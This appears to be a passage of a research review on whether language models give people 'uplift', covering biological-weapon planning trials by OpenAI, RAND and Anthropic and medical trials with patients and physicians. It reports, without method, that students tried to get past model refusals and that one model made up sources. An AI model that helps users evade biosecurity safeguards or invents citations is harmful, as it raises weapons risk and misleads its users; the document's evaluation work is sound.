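The first term covers the right answers that the novice accepts. The bracketed expression is the proportion of all answers that the novice rejects, and "own" is the probability that the novice then answers correctly.

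In the same example, a novice who accepts 80% of the model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones still adopts 60% of answers overall, but the score rises to 0.44. If the novice instead accepts 40% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, the score falls to 0.24. So people who rely on a model equally often can get very different scores.

The same problem affects the result on the Human Pathogen test. Someone who copied every answer from an average model, using no judgement at all, would score 0.411. Someone with quite good judgement, who accepted 90% of the model's right answers and only 37% of its wrong ones, would score 0.413, which is the score the novices achieved. The realised share would be almost the same for both, so a share near 1 doesn't show that novices recognise right answers.

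The model also leaves out that novices could choose between several language models. A novice who picked one at random and always copied its answers would, on average, match the language models' average score. But language models don't always fail on the same questions, so a novice who could tell which of their conflicting answers was right could outscore all of them. The novices' result on Humanity's Last Exam would be consistent with this, if it wasn't luck.

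The estimate of "own" is also uncertain, because people who have a model may put less work into their own answer than controls do, or may learn enough from the model to improve it.

### When the question is already written

Zhang and colleagues conclude that users weren't eliciting the strongest contributions the models could make. On these question sets, not knowing what to ask can't be the whole reason, because experts had already worded the questions and participants could paste them into the chat. Someone who knew no biology should have scored about as well as the best model by pasting every question into it and copying the answers.

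A shortfall therefore means that people did something else. They may have chosen a weaker model, reworded the question, asked about only part of it, or overruled a right answer. Zhang and colleagues' records give some support to each possibility, but they don't show how much each one contributed to the shortfall.

Most participants asked for answers directly. The researchers had a language model label the participants' written reflections, and it found direct requests for an answer, such as pasting in the question, in 80.5% of cases. A case counted if the person did this at least once, so the figure is not the share of questions they pasted in.

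The choice of model could explain much of the gap between novices with a model and the model alone. No single model received much more than a third of the messages, so people often used a model other than the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best model scored twice the average. Novices have little basis for choosing, because weak and strong models can write equally fluent answers. Participants who weren't sure which model to believe mentioned this in about half the cases.

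Rewording is harder to measure, but some of the reflections describe it. Zhang and colleagues print one randomly chosen reflection from each condition for most of the tasks. On the molecular biology test, where novices fell well short of the best model, the participant with model access used a model to set out a procedure and then compared the answer options with it. The participant also asked for separate facts to rule options out and asked the model to check the final answers. This approach leaves much of the judgement about each option to the novice, and misjudging one option loses the whole mark. On the Human Pathogen test, where novices matched the average model, the participant relied on the models to create and check the answers. Both accounts fit the scores, but they are only two anecdotes.

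Another participant noticed that a model's answer changed depending on whether the prompt included the answer choices. One on the long virology task got only generic suggestions until they asked for more exact details. So wording mattered even in this study, and on the longer tasks people still had to work out some of the questions to ask the model.

The participant on VCT had two models that disagreed about whether water would work for one step, and looked for other sources to settle it. They also suspected that one of the models had missed that several options could be right. This format problem could make novices score below the model even if they trusted it completely, because benchmark prompts normally include instructions on how to answer, while a novice may forget to mention that the question has several correct options.

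Assisted novices' scores also rose during the session on most sets, including the Human Pathogen test, while the controls' scores hardly changed. If everyone had pasted in the question at the start and copied the answer, the scores would have stayed flat. Either the novices began by asking less direct questions, or continuing the conversation and comparing models helped them. Under either explanation, a novice who stops at the first answer may lose some of the benefit.

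None of this tests what happens when novices have to frame the problem themselves. Model errors also mattered more in the laboratory. An analysis by SecureBio and the think-tank RAND, as summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, found that models in the 2025 laboratory trial frequently gave incorrect advice. Better judgement might have helped people reject that advice, but it wouldn't have given them the right answer.

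### Checking the answers

Zhang and colleagues report that 83.1% of participants with models tried to verify what the models told them, and that 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing models. They take this as a sign that novices didn't defer completely, and suggest that poor decisions about when to trust a model may partly explain the shortfall. Both figures come from the same labelling of the reflections. Mentioning one check was enough to count, so the 83.1% figure doesn't show how often people checked or whether checking improved their answers.

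The percentages can't be shares of people either, because only 57 people took part, and no group of 57 or fewer could produce both the 2.6% and the 3.9% in the same column of results. Every percentage in that column fits a total of 77. For example, 64 out of 77 is 83.1%, and 40 out of 77 is 51.9%. Each of the 77 is most likely one person's work on one task set, so some people would be counted more than once.

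Some labels are also hard to interpret. "LLM refusal" appears in 22.1% of the control cases, although the controls had no language model that could refuse them. Either the labelling model misread the reflections, or the label records that model's own refusals to read them. Either way, the label doesn't show how often models refused participants' requests. Likewise, the widely repeated finding that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty with safeguards means only that their reflections didn't mention any such difficulty.

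Zhang and colleagues suggest that correcting major errors may account for the gains from model access better than explanations or information gathering do. They estimate that access raised the share of responses labelled as containing such a correction by 37.2 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.6 to 66.5 points, and the label appears in only 16.9% of cases with models and 10.3% without.

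The adjusted estimate shows a 39.5-point rise in feeling overwhelmed with models, but the raw percentage is lower with models (10.4%) than without (20.6%). The researchers warn against using raw percentages to compare the groups. The raw percentages count cases, whereas the adjusted figures count responses. Even so, such large differences between the raw and adjusted figures are a reason not to put much weight on the error-correction result.

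Checking a model's answer helps only if the novice can tell right answers from wrong ones. Controls, who had only the internet, got 5% of the VCT questions and 10% of the Human Pathogen questions right, so a novice who rejects a model's answer and relies on their own research will usually submit a wrong one. Novices may be better at checking than these scores imply, because confirming an answer is easier than finding it. Measuring that ability would require knowing how often participants' checks led them to reject right answers and wrong ones, which the study doesn't report.

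### Confidence

The study's closest measure of this is its confidence ratings. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they scored about 0.45 on average, while equally confident controls scored about 0.35. People with models also gave very high ratings more often. So a novice who felt certain of an answer was more likely to be wrong than right, and would have had little reason to keep asking the model.

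Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was closer to their accuracy. This is correct, especially at moderate and high confidence, but it doesn't show that they had become better at judging answers. Someone who copied every answer from a model that is right 45% of the time and always felt certain would also score 0.45 at full confidence. That person would look better calibrated than the controls without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

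The relevant measure of recognition is how much more often people were right when confident than when doubtful. Even this would be imperfect, because people rated their confidence in the answer they submitted rather than the model's. Someone who correctly rejects a model's answer and then guesses should have low confidence, and so should someone who can't decide whether to believe the model.

### Did people who deferred more do better?

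Zhang and colleagues say in their discussion that more deference to the models was associated with better performance, which would mean that novices lost marks by trusting the models too little. But they give no coefficient for this association. Their statistical tables estimate how access to a model changed people's behaviour, and none relates a person's deference to their score. The list of labels doesn't include one for deference either.

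The claim may rest on the overall pattern that the best models alone often beat people using models. In the simple copying formula, more copying raises the score whenever the model is better than the novice, which it clearly was on most of these sets. But this argument relies on averages, and it would be wrong for Humanity's Last Exam if the novices' lead there was real, because copying even the best model every time would have lowered their score from 0.278 to 0.211.

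Even a correlation between deference and scores wouldn't show whether copying the models' answers affects scores. People probably copy more readily on questions where the models agree with each other, and these questions may be easier. Copying would then correlate with high scores even if it had no effect on them.

The incentives may also have encouraged people to do more than copy the model's answers. The researchers paid them by the hour ($28 for the written questions and $50 for the coding tasks), asked them to keep notes and invited them to reflect on whether they had learned the underlying biology. Participants may have felt that pasting in a question and submitting the first reply wasn't doing the job properly. Someone who cared only about the answer might defer to the model more and, on most of these tests, score higher.

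Small samples limit all these comparisons. Ten people supplied the answers for six of the eight sets, so one or two unusually careful or trusting people could noticeably change the results. The participants may not all have been complete beginners, since a printed reflection from one of the LAB-Bench controls mentions past laboratory work.

The chat records could provide a more direct test. The researchers' system automatically logged every query except those to Gemini's Deep Research feature, which participants used in 37.5% of tasks. For each wrong answer, someone could check whether the right one had appeared in the conversation. If it hadn't, pasting the original question into the same model would show whether the participant's wording was the reason.

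## Planning trials: how results differ between novices and experts

Zhang and colleagues gave language models only to novices, so their study can't test the prediction that people who know some biology should gain more from the same models. Most of the evidence on that prediction comes from planning trials, in which participants write out how someone might obtain or make a biological weapon and specialists grade the result. Participants do no laboratory work, so a lack of manual skill can't lower their scores. They usually start from a broad goal and have to decide what to ask.

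### A classroom exercise

The earliest of these studies, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), had no control group and no grading. It describes a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which three groups of three or four people, mostly students without a science background, spent one hour questioning chatbots about how someone might cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer and could use GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models. People with graduate training in the sciences did not take part.

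At the end, each group reported what it had found and how hard it had been to get answers. Two groups had to work around occasional refusals, and the third met none. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make dangerous agents accessible to people with little or no laboratory training. They describe the exercise as qualitative and not a rigorous experiment. Because it had no control group, it can't show how much the students would have found with a search engine. The students had also already heard experts discuss biological risks in the same course.

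The exercise does show how a model can help novices work out what to ask. One answer often gave the students what they needed for the next question, so they could learn from a chatbot that a technique existed and then ask about it. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) describes this as a possible advantage over search engines, since a model can mention things the user didn't know to ask about. Recognising mistakes is harder. Soice and colleagues point out that the chatbots left out an important technical requirement, but they don't say whether any of the students noticed. Someone without training would have had little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

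### OpenAI's trial of students and experts

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports the first large trial to include both novices and experts. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone had up to five hours to complete five written research tasks, and specialists from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used a model.

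Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, while students gained 0.25 points. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests. Still, the experts' gain in accuracy was about 3.5 times the students', as the explanation predicts.

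But the two groups didn't use the same model. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which sometimes refused. OpenAI noticed that the students spent a fair amount of time trying to get past the safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to look for refusals and technical errors, and found a smaller gap, with 28 affected responses among the students and 17 among the experts.

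The research version also wrote longer answers, in one example listing 18 items where the standard version listed 10. It gave more figures and sources, though it had made up some of the sources. The graders gave marks for including particular steps and details, so a participant could score higher by copying out a longer list, without asking a better question or catching any errors. OpenAI mentions a related problem with its completeness scores, since people who find a detail online don't always write it down.

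OpenAI also avoids drawing strong conclusions from comparing the two groups, in its case because its students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25.

The comparison would be imprecise even if everyone had used the same model. The experts' gain in accuracy was 0.63 points larger than the students'. If we assume that people's average scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each of the four groups of 25, the standard error of this difference is 1.5 × √(4/25) = 0.6 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −0.5 to 1.8 points, so the students' true gain might be larger than the experts'.

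The participants' behaviour gives some support to the explanation. OpenAI read ten responses from each group, all of which included conversations with the model, and found that the experts asked more detailed questions. About half the students but very few of the experts used language models every day, and the students often seemed to send more messages during the trial. Yet OpenAI found no effect of earlier experience with language models on accuracy. Knowing the subject may therefore matter more than being used to chatbots, although the samples were too small to establish this.

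On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it. A few people in both groups never used the model, which would have lowered the measured gains.

### RAND's teams

RAND's study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) included a team chosen for its skill with language models. Fifteen teams played the part of attackers and wrote plans over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Twelve of the teams had three members with mixed skills, ideally a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models.

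These twelve teams covered four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model, either model A or model B. RAND doesn't name the models, which dated from the summer of 2023. Specialists scored every plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), so a plan weak in either respect scored low.

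The mixed teams with a model averaged 3.30 and those without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.64). For the third scenario, Mouton and colleagues added three teams with other backgrounds. A dash in the table means there was no such team.

| Team in the third scenario | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed skills | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
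| Little experience of biology or language models | – | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Language-model specialists without biology experience | – | – | 5.24 |

The two inexperienced teams had the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15. No inexperienced team worked without a model, so these scores don't measure how much the model helped, and they aren't evidence that novices can't use one. The teams planned badly, but they would presumably have done so with only the internet too.

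The language-model specialists had the highest score of any team, despite lacking biology expertise. Mouton and colleagues read the team's chat logs and consulted its members. They attribute its high biology score mainly to diligent reading of the scientific literature rather than to skill with the model. The team also didn't rely on the model for the central part of its operational plan.

The score is probably also too high. Because this team started late, only four specialists graded its plan instead of eight, without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The same reduction would lower its score to about 4.7, below the best mixed team's 5.11 but well above the others in its scenario. A single team is weak evidence, but its result suggests that capable people without biology training can make considerable progress by reading.

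Some of the mixed teams had trouble judging the models' answers. In the first scenario, the team with model B said it had found the information it needed, but it received the lowest score of the twelve. Another team with the same model found that it had to do more fact-checking as time went on, and a third thought that checking might cancel out the benefit. Mouton and colleagues suggest that model B's users may have accepted inaccurate answers or lost time verifying them, but they can't distinguish these explanations with their data. Model A refused to answer so many detailed questions that its users often went back to searching the web.

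All of these people were researchers, and most worked in teams with some biology experience, so the lack of a gain is weak evidence about novices. It does show that putting a biologist on the team wasn't enough to make these models useful, perhaps because the models refused too often or lacked the relevant knowledge.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Later trials avoided refusals by using models without safeguards. Most of the published results come from Anthropic. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and credits only Anthropic with such a trial, so it evidently leaves out OpenAI's 2024 study.

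Participants in Anthropic's trials had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They could use any software but got no specific guidance on using it. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The table gives the average scores from the 2025 system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models.

| Model | Participants | Score with internet only | Score with model | Ratio |
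|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Outside contractors | 24% | 50% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic staff | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside contractors | 25% | 42% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Outside contractors | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |

Anthropic's staff presumably knew its models better than the contractors did, so if skill with the model were the main limit, the staff should have gained much more from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gained 30 points, and the contractors gained 26. This is only a rough test, because Anthropic doesn't report how many people took part or how much biology each group knew, and it tested several versions of the model.

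Scores also varied more among people who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a spread that Anthropic gives as about ±20 points, compared with ±9 for those without the model. If these are standard deviations, some people got far more help from the model than others, as they would if success depended on the user's skill. But the spread with Opus 4 was ±13, the same as for its controls. Perhaps results with a better model depend less on the user's skill. The smaller spread could also be chance, since the later trial had only eight to ten people in each group.

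Opus 4 added 38 points and Sonnet 4 added 17, although Anthropic used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. Nobody had taught the Opus 4 group to ask better questions, so a stronger model was apparently enough to raise the results. This counts against the idea that users' lack of skill sets a fixed limit on what they can gain, though skilled users might still have gained more from Opus 4.

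But the higher-scoring plans still weren't workable. Every plan in the Claude 4 trial had critical failures, whether or not the participant had access to a model. In the trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one staff member scored 91%, but Anthropic reports that even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A novice could therefore get most of the information right and still miss an error that would make the plan fail.

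Anthropic doesn't say how many of these errors came from the models and how many from the participants. In a separate exercise, Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for three days, and both models still made critical errors. An expert may be better at noticing such errors, but the two exercises used different tasks, so we can't tell from them how many more an expert would have caught.

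In another risk test in the Claude 4 card, Anthropic compared the models' answers to 33 questions about biological weapons with those of human experts, and treated a model working alone as a stand-in for a novice with a model's help. This in effect assumes a realised share of 1, which is cautious for a safety test but leaves untested whether novices can obtain and use everything the model knows. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, well below Anthropic's threshold of 27.

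#### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has since tested people with much more training. In a virus-reconstruction task, PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet (Anthropic, *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5, 2025). The company's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reportedly covers a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, in which the average score was 64% with a model and 37% without. The gain was statistically significant, but no plan was judged fully workable. OpenAI and Google mostly publish benchmark results for their recent models working alone, which can't show whether trained users gain more.

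The ratio was 2.5 for the contractors and 1.7 for the biologists in 2026 (64 divided by 37), but this doesn't establish that novices gain more, because the tasks, models and marking were all different. Marking alone can change the ratio a great deal. When Deloitte updated its rubric, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53, a drop larger than the gap between many of the results one would want to compare.

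The biologists gained 27 points, which shows that people with doctorates can still learn something useful from a model. They still made errors, though, so a doctorate doesn't guarantee success at this kind of task. Someone trained in one branch of biology may be close to a novice in another.

### How scoring can create or hide a difference

A smaller gain for novices than for experts wouldn't prove that novices used the model badly, even if both groups had the same model and the same task. Novices may have learned just as much but started so low that their scores hardly moved. OpenAI's way of marking accuracy could have produced this floor effect, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the task.

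Suppose a task has five steps, each worth one point, and a participant gets each step right with probability p. If every step counts separately, the expected score is 5p. If marking stops at the first mistake, it is

expected score = p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵

Suppose a model raises p, the chance of getting each step right, by 0.1 for everyone, from 0.3 to 0.4 for students and from 0.8 to 0.9 for experts. If each step is marked separately, both groups gain half a point. If marking stops at the first mistake, the students' score rises from 0.43 to 0.66 and the experts' from 2.69 to 3.69, so the experts gain more than four times as much.

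Grading a plan only up to its first mistake is a reasonable way to estimate whether the plan would work, because an early mistake in a real project can ruin everything that follows. But this method is poor at showing who is better at questioning a model.

Experts, by contrast, can score so high without a model that they have little room to improve. Someone who already scores 9 out of 10 can gain at most one point, however good the model is. This ceiling probably had little effect on the experts in OpenAI's trial, since very few people scored 9 or 10 on four of the five tasks. It is more likely to limit gains on easy tasks, such as those in Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, where everyone did well.

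The choice of measure can also change the answer. In this invented example, novices and experts use the same model on the same task:

| | Without model | With model | Gain in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 30% | 20 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Experts | 50% | 80% | 30 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The experts gained more in points, the novices gained more as a ratio, and the two groups gained almost equally in odds. OpenAI reports gains in points, while Anthropic sets its safety thresholds mainly as ratios. Experts have less room to improve as a ratio because they score higher without a model. The experts scored 37% with only the internet, so their largest possible ratio is 2.7. The novices scored 25%, so theirs is 4. Even with perfect plans, neither group could reach the ratio of 5 that Anthropic regards as a sign of significant additional risk. Anthropic also has a separate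 threshold for the score itself.

Points are therefore the better measure for comparing what users got from a model, as long as neither group scores near the top or bottom of the scale. The realised share would be better still, but none of these trials reports what a model working alone would score on the same plan.

### Does expert or novice uplift matter more?

People who study these risks disagree about whether to worry more about novices or experts, and the disagreement is partly about timing. Those who worry more about experts argue that trained people can ask precise questions and reject bad answers, so they will benefit from a new model long before novices do. They add that if regulators wait for a trial in which novices succeed, experts may already have had dangerous help for years.

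Past cases are some reason to worry about trained people. Sandbrink points out that the lead scientist of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, had a PhD in virology but may not have understood the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist was a microbiologist who specialised in food production. Both men had gaps that a good explanation might have filled, and filling one gap takes less help than teaching a whole subject. But a person with a basic misunderstanding may not know to ask about it, so a model that corrects it unprompted would be more useful to them than one that only answers their questions.

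The opposing argument is that novices have the most to gain, because they start with so little, and that there are far more of them. AISI's finding that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol suggests that the gain can be large in relative terms. Numbers matter because the added risk from any group depends on its size:

added risk = number of people × share who would try × increase in their chance of success

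The United States has roughly 300 million people and perhaps 200,000 with doctorates in biology, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. If the same share of each group would try to cause mass harm, the increase in an expert's chance of success would have to be 1,500 times as large as a novice's to add as much risk. An increase of 3 percentage points for experts would add as much risk as an increase of 0.002 points for novices, which is too small for any feasible trial to detect.

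The dispute depends on whether novices' gain at dangerous work is tiny or zero, and on whether trained people are as unlikely to attempt it as everyone else. These questions cannot be answered with uplift trials or planning scores. The calculation also counts every successful attack as equally bad, although an expert's attack might cause far more harm.

The planning trials don't establish that experts benefit first, though the argument is plausible. Only OpenAI's trial gave models to separate groups of novices and experts on the same tasks, and the two groups used different versions of the model. A better trial would give everyone the same model without refusals, score each step separately, and record which errors participants noticed. Because experts differ widely in what they already know, each could serve as their own control by doing one task with the model and a matched task without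 it, in random order.

Such a trial would also eventually need to go beyond written plans to laboratory work. Epoch AI argues that existing evaluations leave out physical obstacles that sceptics consider decisive, and that answering the sceptics probably requires laboratory trials. No laboratory trial seems to have measured how much trained biologists gain from a model. The best evidence on how people with professional knowledge use a model comes from physicians.

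## Medical trials that followed each step of the conversation

Medical researchers have tested language models with physicians and with members of the public. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel to the biology studies, a trial with members of the public run from the University of Oxford. The researchers scored the models alone, scored people using the same models, and checked whether the right answer ever appeared in the conversation. A preprint came out in 2025 under the title *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

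### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems people might face at home, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed where the right response fell on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

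The researchers recruited 1,298 British adults online in 2024 and paid them £2.25 each. They randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers) or no model. Those without a model could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of them meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios, and those with a model had to send it at least one message. All participants then chose what to do and named the medical conditions behind their choice. An answer counted as right if at least one condition they named was on the doctors' list.

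| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Controls | about 48% at most | no significant difference from people with a model |

The 48% follows from an odds ratio that Bean and colleagues report: controls had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that people with a model had. Using these figures, the realised share is

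realised share = (0.345 − 0.48) / (0.949 − 0.48) = −0.29

People correctly named the condition less often with a model than with their usual sources, although the models alone were almost always right. The control group may have had an advantage because the scenarios involved common conditions, which the health service's website covers well.

The realised share for the course of action is close to zero, but this result is less informative because even perfect use of an average model would have added only about 13 points. The models alone were right 56% of the time, and participants overall were right 43% of the time.

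### Where the right answers went missing

Bean and colleagues searched every conversation for the conditions the model had mentioned. GPT-4o named a relevant one in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of about 69%. This makes it possible to estimate three of the links in the chain from a model's knowledge to a user's success:

- K (knowledge) = 0.949, the models' score when they had the full scenario
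- A (asking) = 0.686 / 0.949 = 0.72
- R (recognition) = 0.345 / 0.686 = 0.50

Like any written test, this task requires little hands-on skill. Of every 100 cases, the models could solve about 95 and named a relevant condition to the user in about 69, but the user's final answer included one in at most 34 or 35. So users lost more right answers by leaving out conditions the model had named than by asking badly.

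These estimates are rough. The true R is probably below 0.50, because 34.5% is an upper limit and some participants would have known the condition without the model's help. The estimate of A may be too low, because longer lists are more likely to include a right condition, and a model given a full scenario and asked for all the relevant conditions may well write a longer list than it would in a chat.

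The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Command R+ named a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average.

Poor judgement may explain only part of this. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a general practitioner who worked on the study writes that participants didn't always notice or remember a diagnosis the chatbot had mentioned. Some may also have left out a condition because they had already decided to go to hospital and its name no longer seemed important. Both would lower R as calculated here, although neither involves rejecting a right answer.

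To find out why the models missed conditions they could identify, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users added more symptoms later, and the other nine apparently never did. With only 30 conversations, the true proportion of incomplete first messages could be between about 36% and 70%.

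One user with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on a term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". But one participant with the kidney-stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms and steered it back to the correct answer, so people without medical training can sometimes correct a model.

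### One headache, two conversations

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a potentially fatal bleed around the brain. Two participants given this case each described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters story, focuses on the difference in wording between one participant's "worst headache ever" and the other's "terrible" headache. Bean and colleagues also note that only the participant who got the right advice mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. A sudden start is one of the main signs that distinguish this kind of bleeding from a migraine, for which a dark room would be reasonable advice.

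The first participant failed at asking, by leaving out that the pain was sudden, which the scenario states. Someone without medical training might not see why that matters. K was probably not the problem, because GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of its answers when it had the full scenarios. Recognition played no part, because the model gave this participant no right answer to recognise.

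The model's replies also contributed to the failure. A doctor who heard about a terrible headache and a stiff neck would ask how the headache had started, and would worry about meningitis even if it had started slowly. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. If GPT-4o's reply had included one good question, the first participant could have answered it easily. The asking link therefore depends on the model as well as the user, and better questions from the model could raise A without any change in the user's skill.

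A language model can give different answers to the same message, so two conversations can't prove that the missing detail caused the bad advice. Sending each participant's messages to GPT-4o many times, with and without the detail, would show how much the detail affected the advice.

### Simulated patients did better than real ones

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes use a second language model to play the user. Bean and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o act as the patient in 300 conversations. They instructed it to behave as if it had no medical knowledge, use everyday language and keep its messages short.

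The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, well above the real participants on both. Their score on conditions was still about 34 percentage points below that of the models alone. Some of the loss in the trial may therefore come from summarising a case in a few short messages, whether the patient is real or simulated.

The simulations were also poor at predicting which scenarios real people would find hard. When choosing a course of action, the ten simulated patients either all chose correctly or all chose wrongly in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Real participants varied much more. With GPT-4o as the adviser, real people scored only about 3 points higher on scenarios where the simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real scores.

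This is a reason not to replace the novices in a biology trial with simulated ones, despite the savings. Simulated novices may leave out fewer important facts than real ones and overlook fewer answers on the screen, so a trial that used them would probably overstate what people gain. However, Bean and colleagues tried only one set of instructions for the simulated patient. Simulations that copied the omissions and misreadings in real transcripts might be more realistic, but researchers would still have to check them against real people.

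Models' exam scores were also a poor predictor of how well people did with their help. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on medical licensing questions about the conditions in a scenario, while people using that model on the scenario scored below 20%.

All three models in the trial are now old. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports OpenAI's response that its current models are much better at health questions and that it has phased out the one in the study. But the general practitioner in Business Standard writes that studies of newer models in patient triage suggest the same problems. CNA also quotes Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher who has run similar trials with physicians, as saying that people may ask about invented symptoms differently from their own. Someone in real pain is unlikely to forget where it hurts, so the trial may exaggerate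 how much patients leave out.

### Do physicians lose less?

Lack of training doesn't seem to be the only reason people lose right answers when they use a model. In the first well-known test of this, physicians did not do nearly as well as the model they were using. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work on up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Graders marked the final diagnosis and the physicians' reasoning, including the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis.

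Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The realised share was therefore (76 − 74) / (92 − 74) = 0.11. The score for GPT-4 alone is imprecise because it comes from three runs of six cases, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the control group runs from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined their prompt, while the physicians had no training in writing one.

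Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have helped. But the physicians had the whole case in writing, so they could have given the model all the facts without knowing which ones mattered. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test why the physicians fell short. They may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it.

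Later trials mostly found larger gains. The table compares those that also have a score for the model alone.

| Trial | Without model | With model | Model alone | Realised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 0.11 |
| Goh and colleagues, patient management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 0.91 |
| Everett and colleagues, model's opinion first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 0.83 |
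| Everett and colleagues, model's opinion second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 0.58 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 0.51 |
| Chanda and colleagues, skin disease | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 0.71 |

The second row comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 92 physicians who had to decide on tests and treatment. It used the same model as the diagnostic trial, had similar participants and began at almost the same time, yet physicians with GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 alone. Part of the gain may come from the marking, because graders gave points for good suggestions without deducting any for bad ones, so someone who copied a long list from the model could do well. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized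 Surgical Care*, another review, adds that the two trials differed in the task and in the information available, so neither result shows how well physicians use a model in general.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) reused the cases and marking scheme from the diagnostic trial. Their 70 physicians used a customised version of GPT-4, and a member of the team showed them how to paste the whole case into it. Physicians saw the model's opinion either before or after forming their own. The model also compared the two opinions, automatically for physicians who had formed their own first and on request for those who had seen the model's first.

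Both groups did much better than physicians with ordinary resources, and neither was significantly worse than the model alone. The model alone scored 90% according to the abstract but 87% according to the results section. With the higher figure, the two realised shares fall to 0.67 and 0.47, still well above 0.11. Much of the loss in the first trial was therefore probably avoidable, though Everett and colleagues changed several things at once and can't say which helped.

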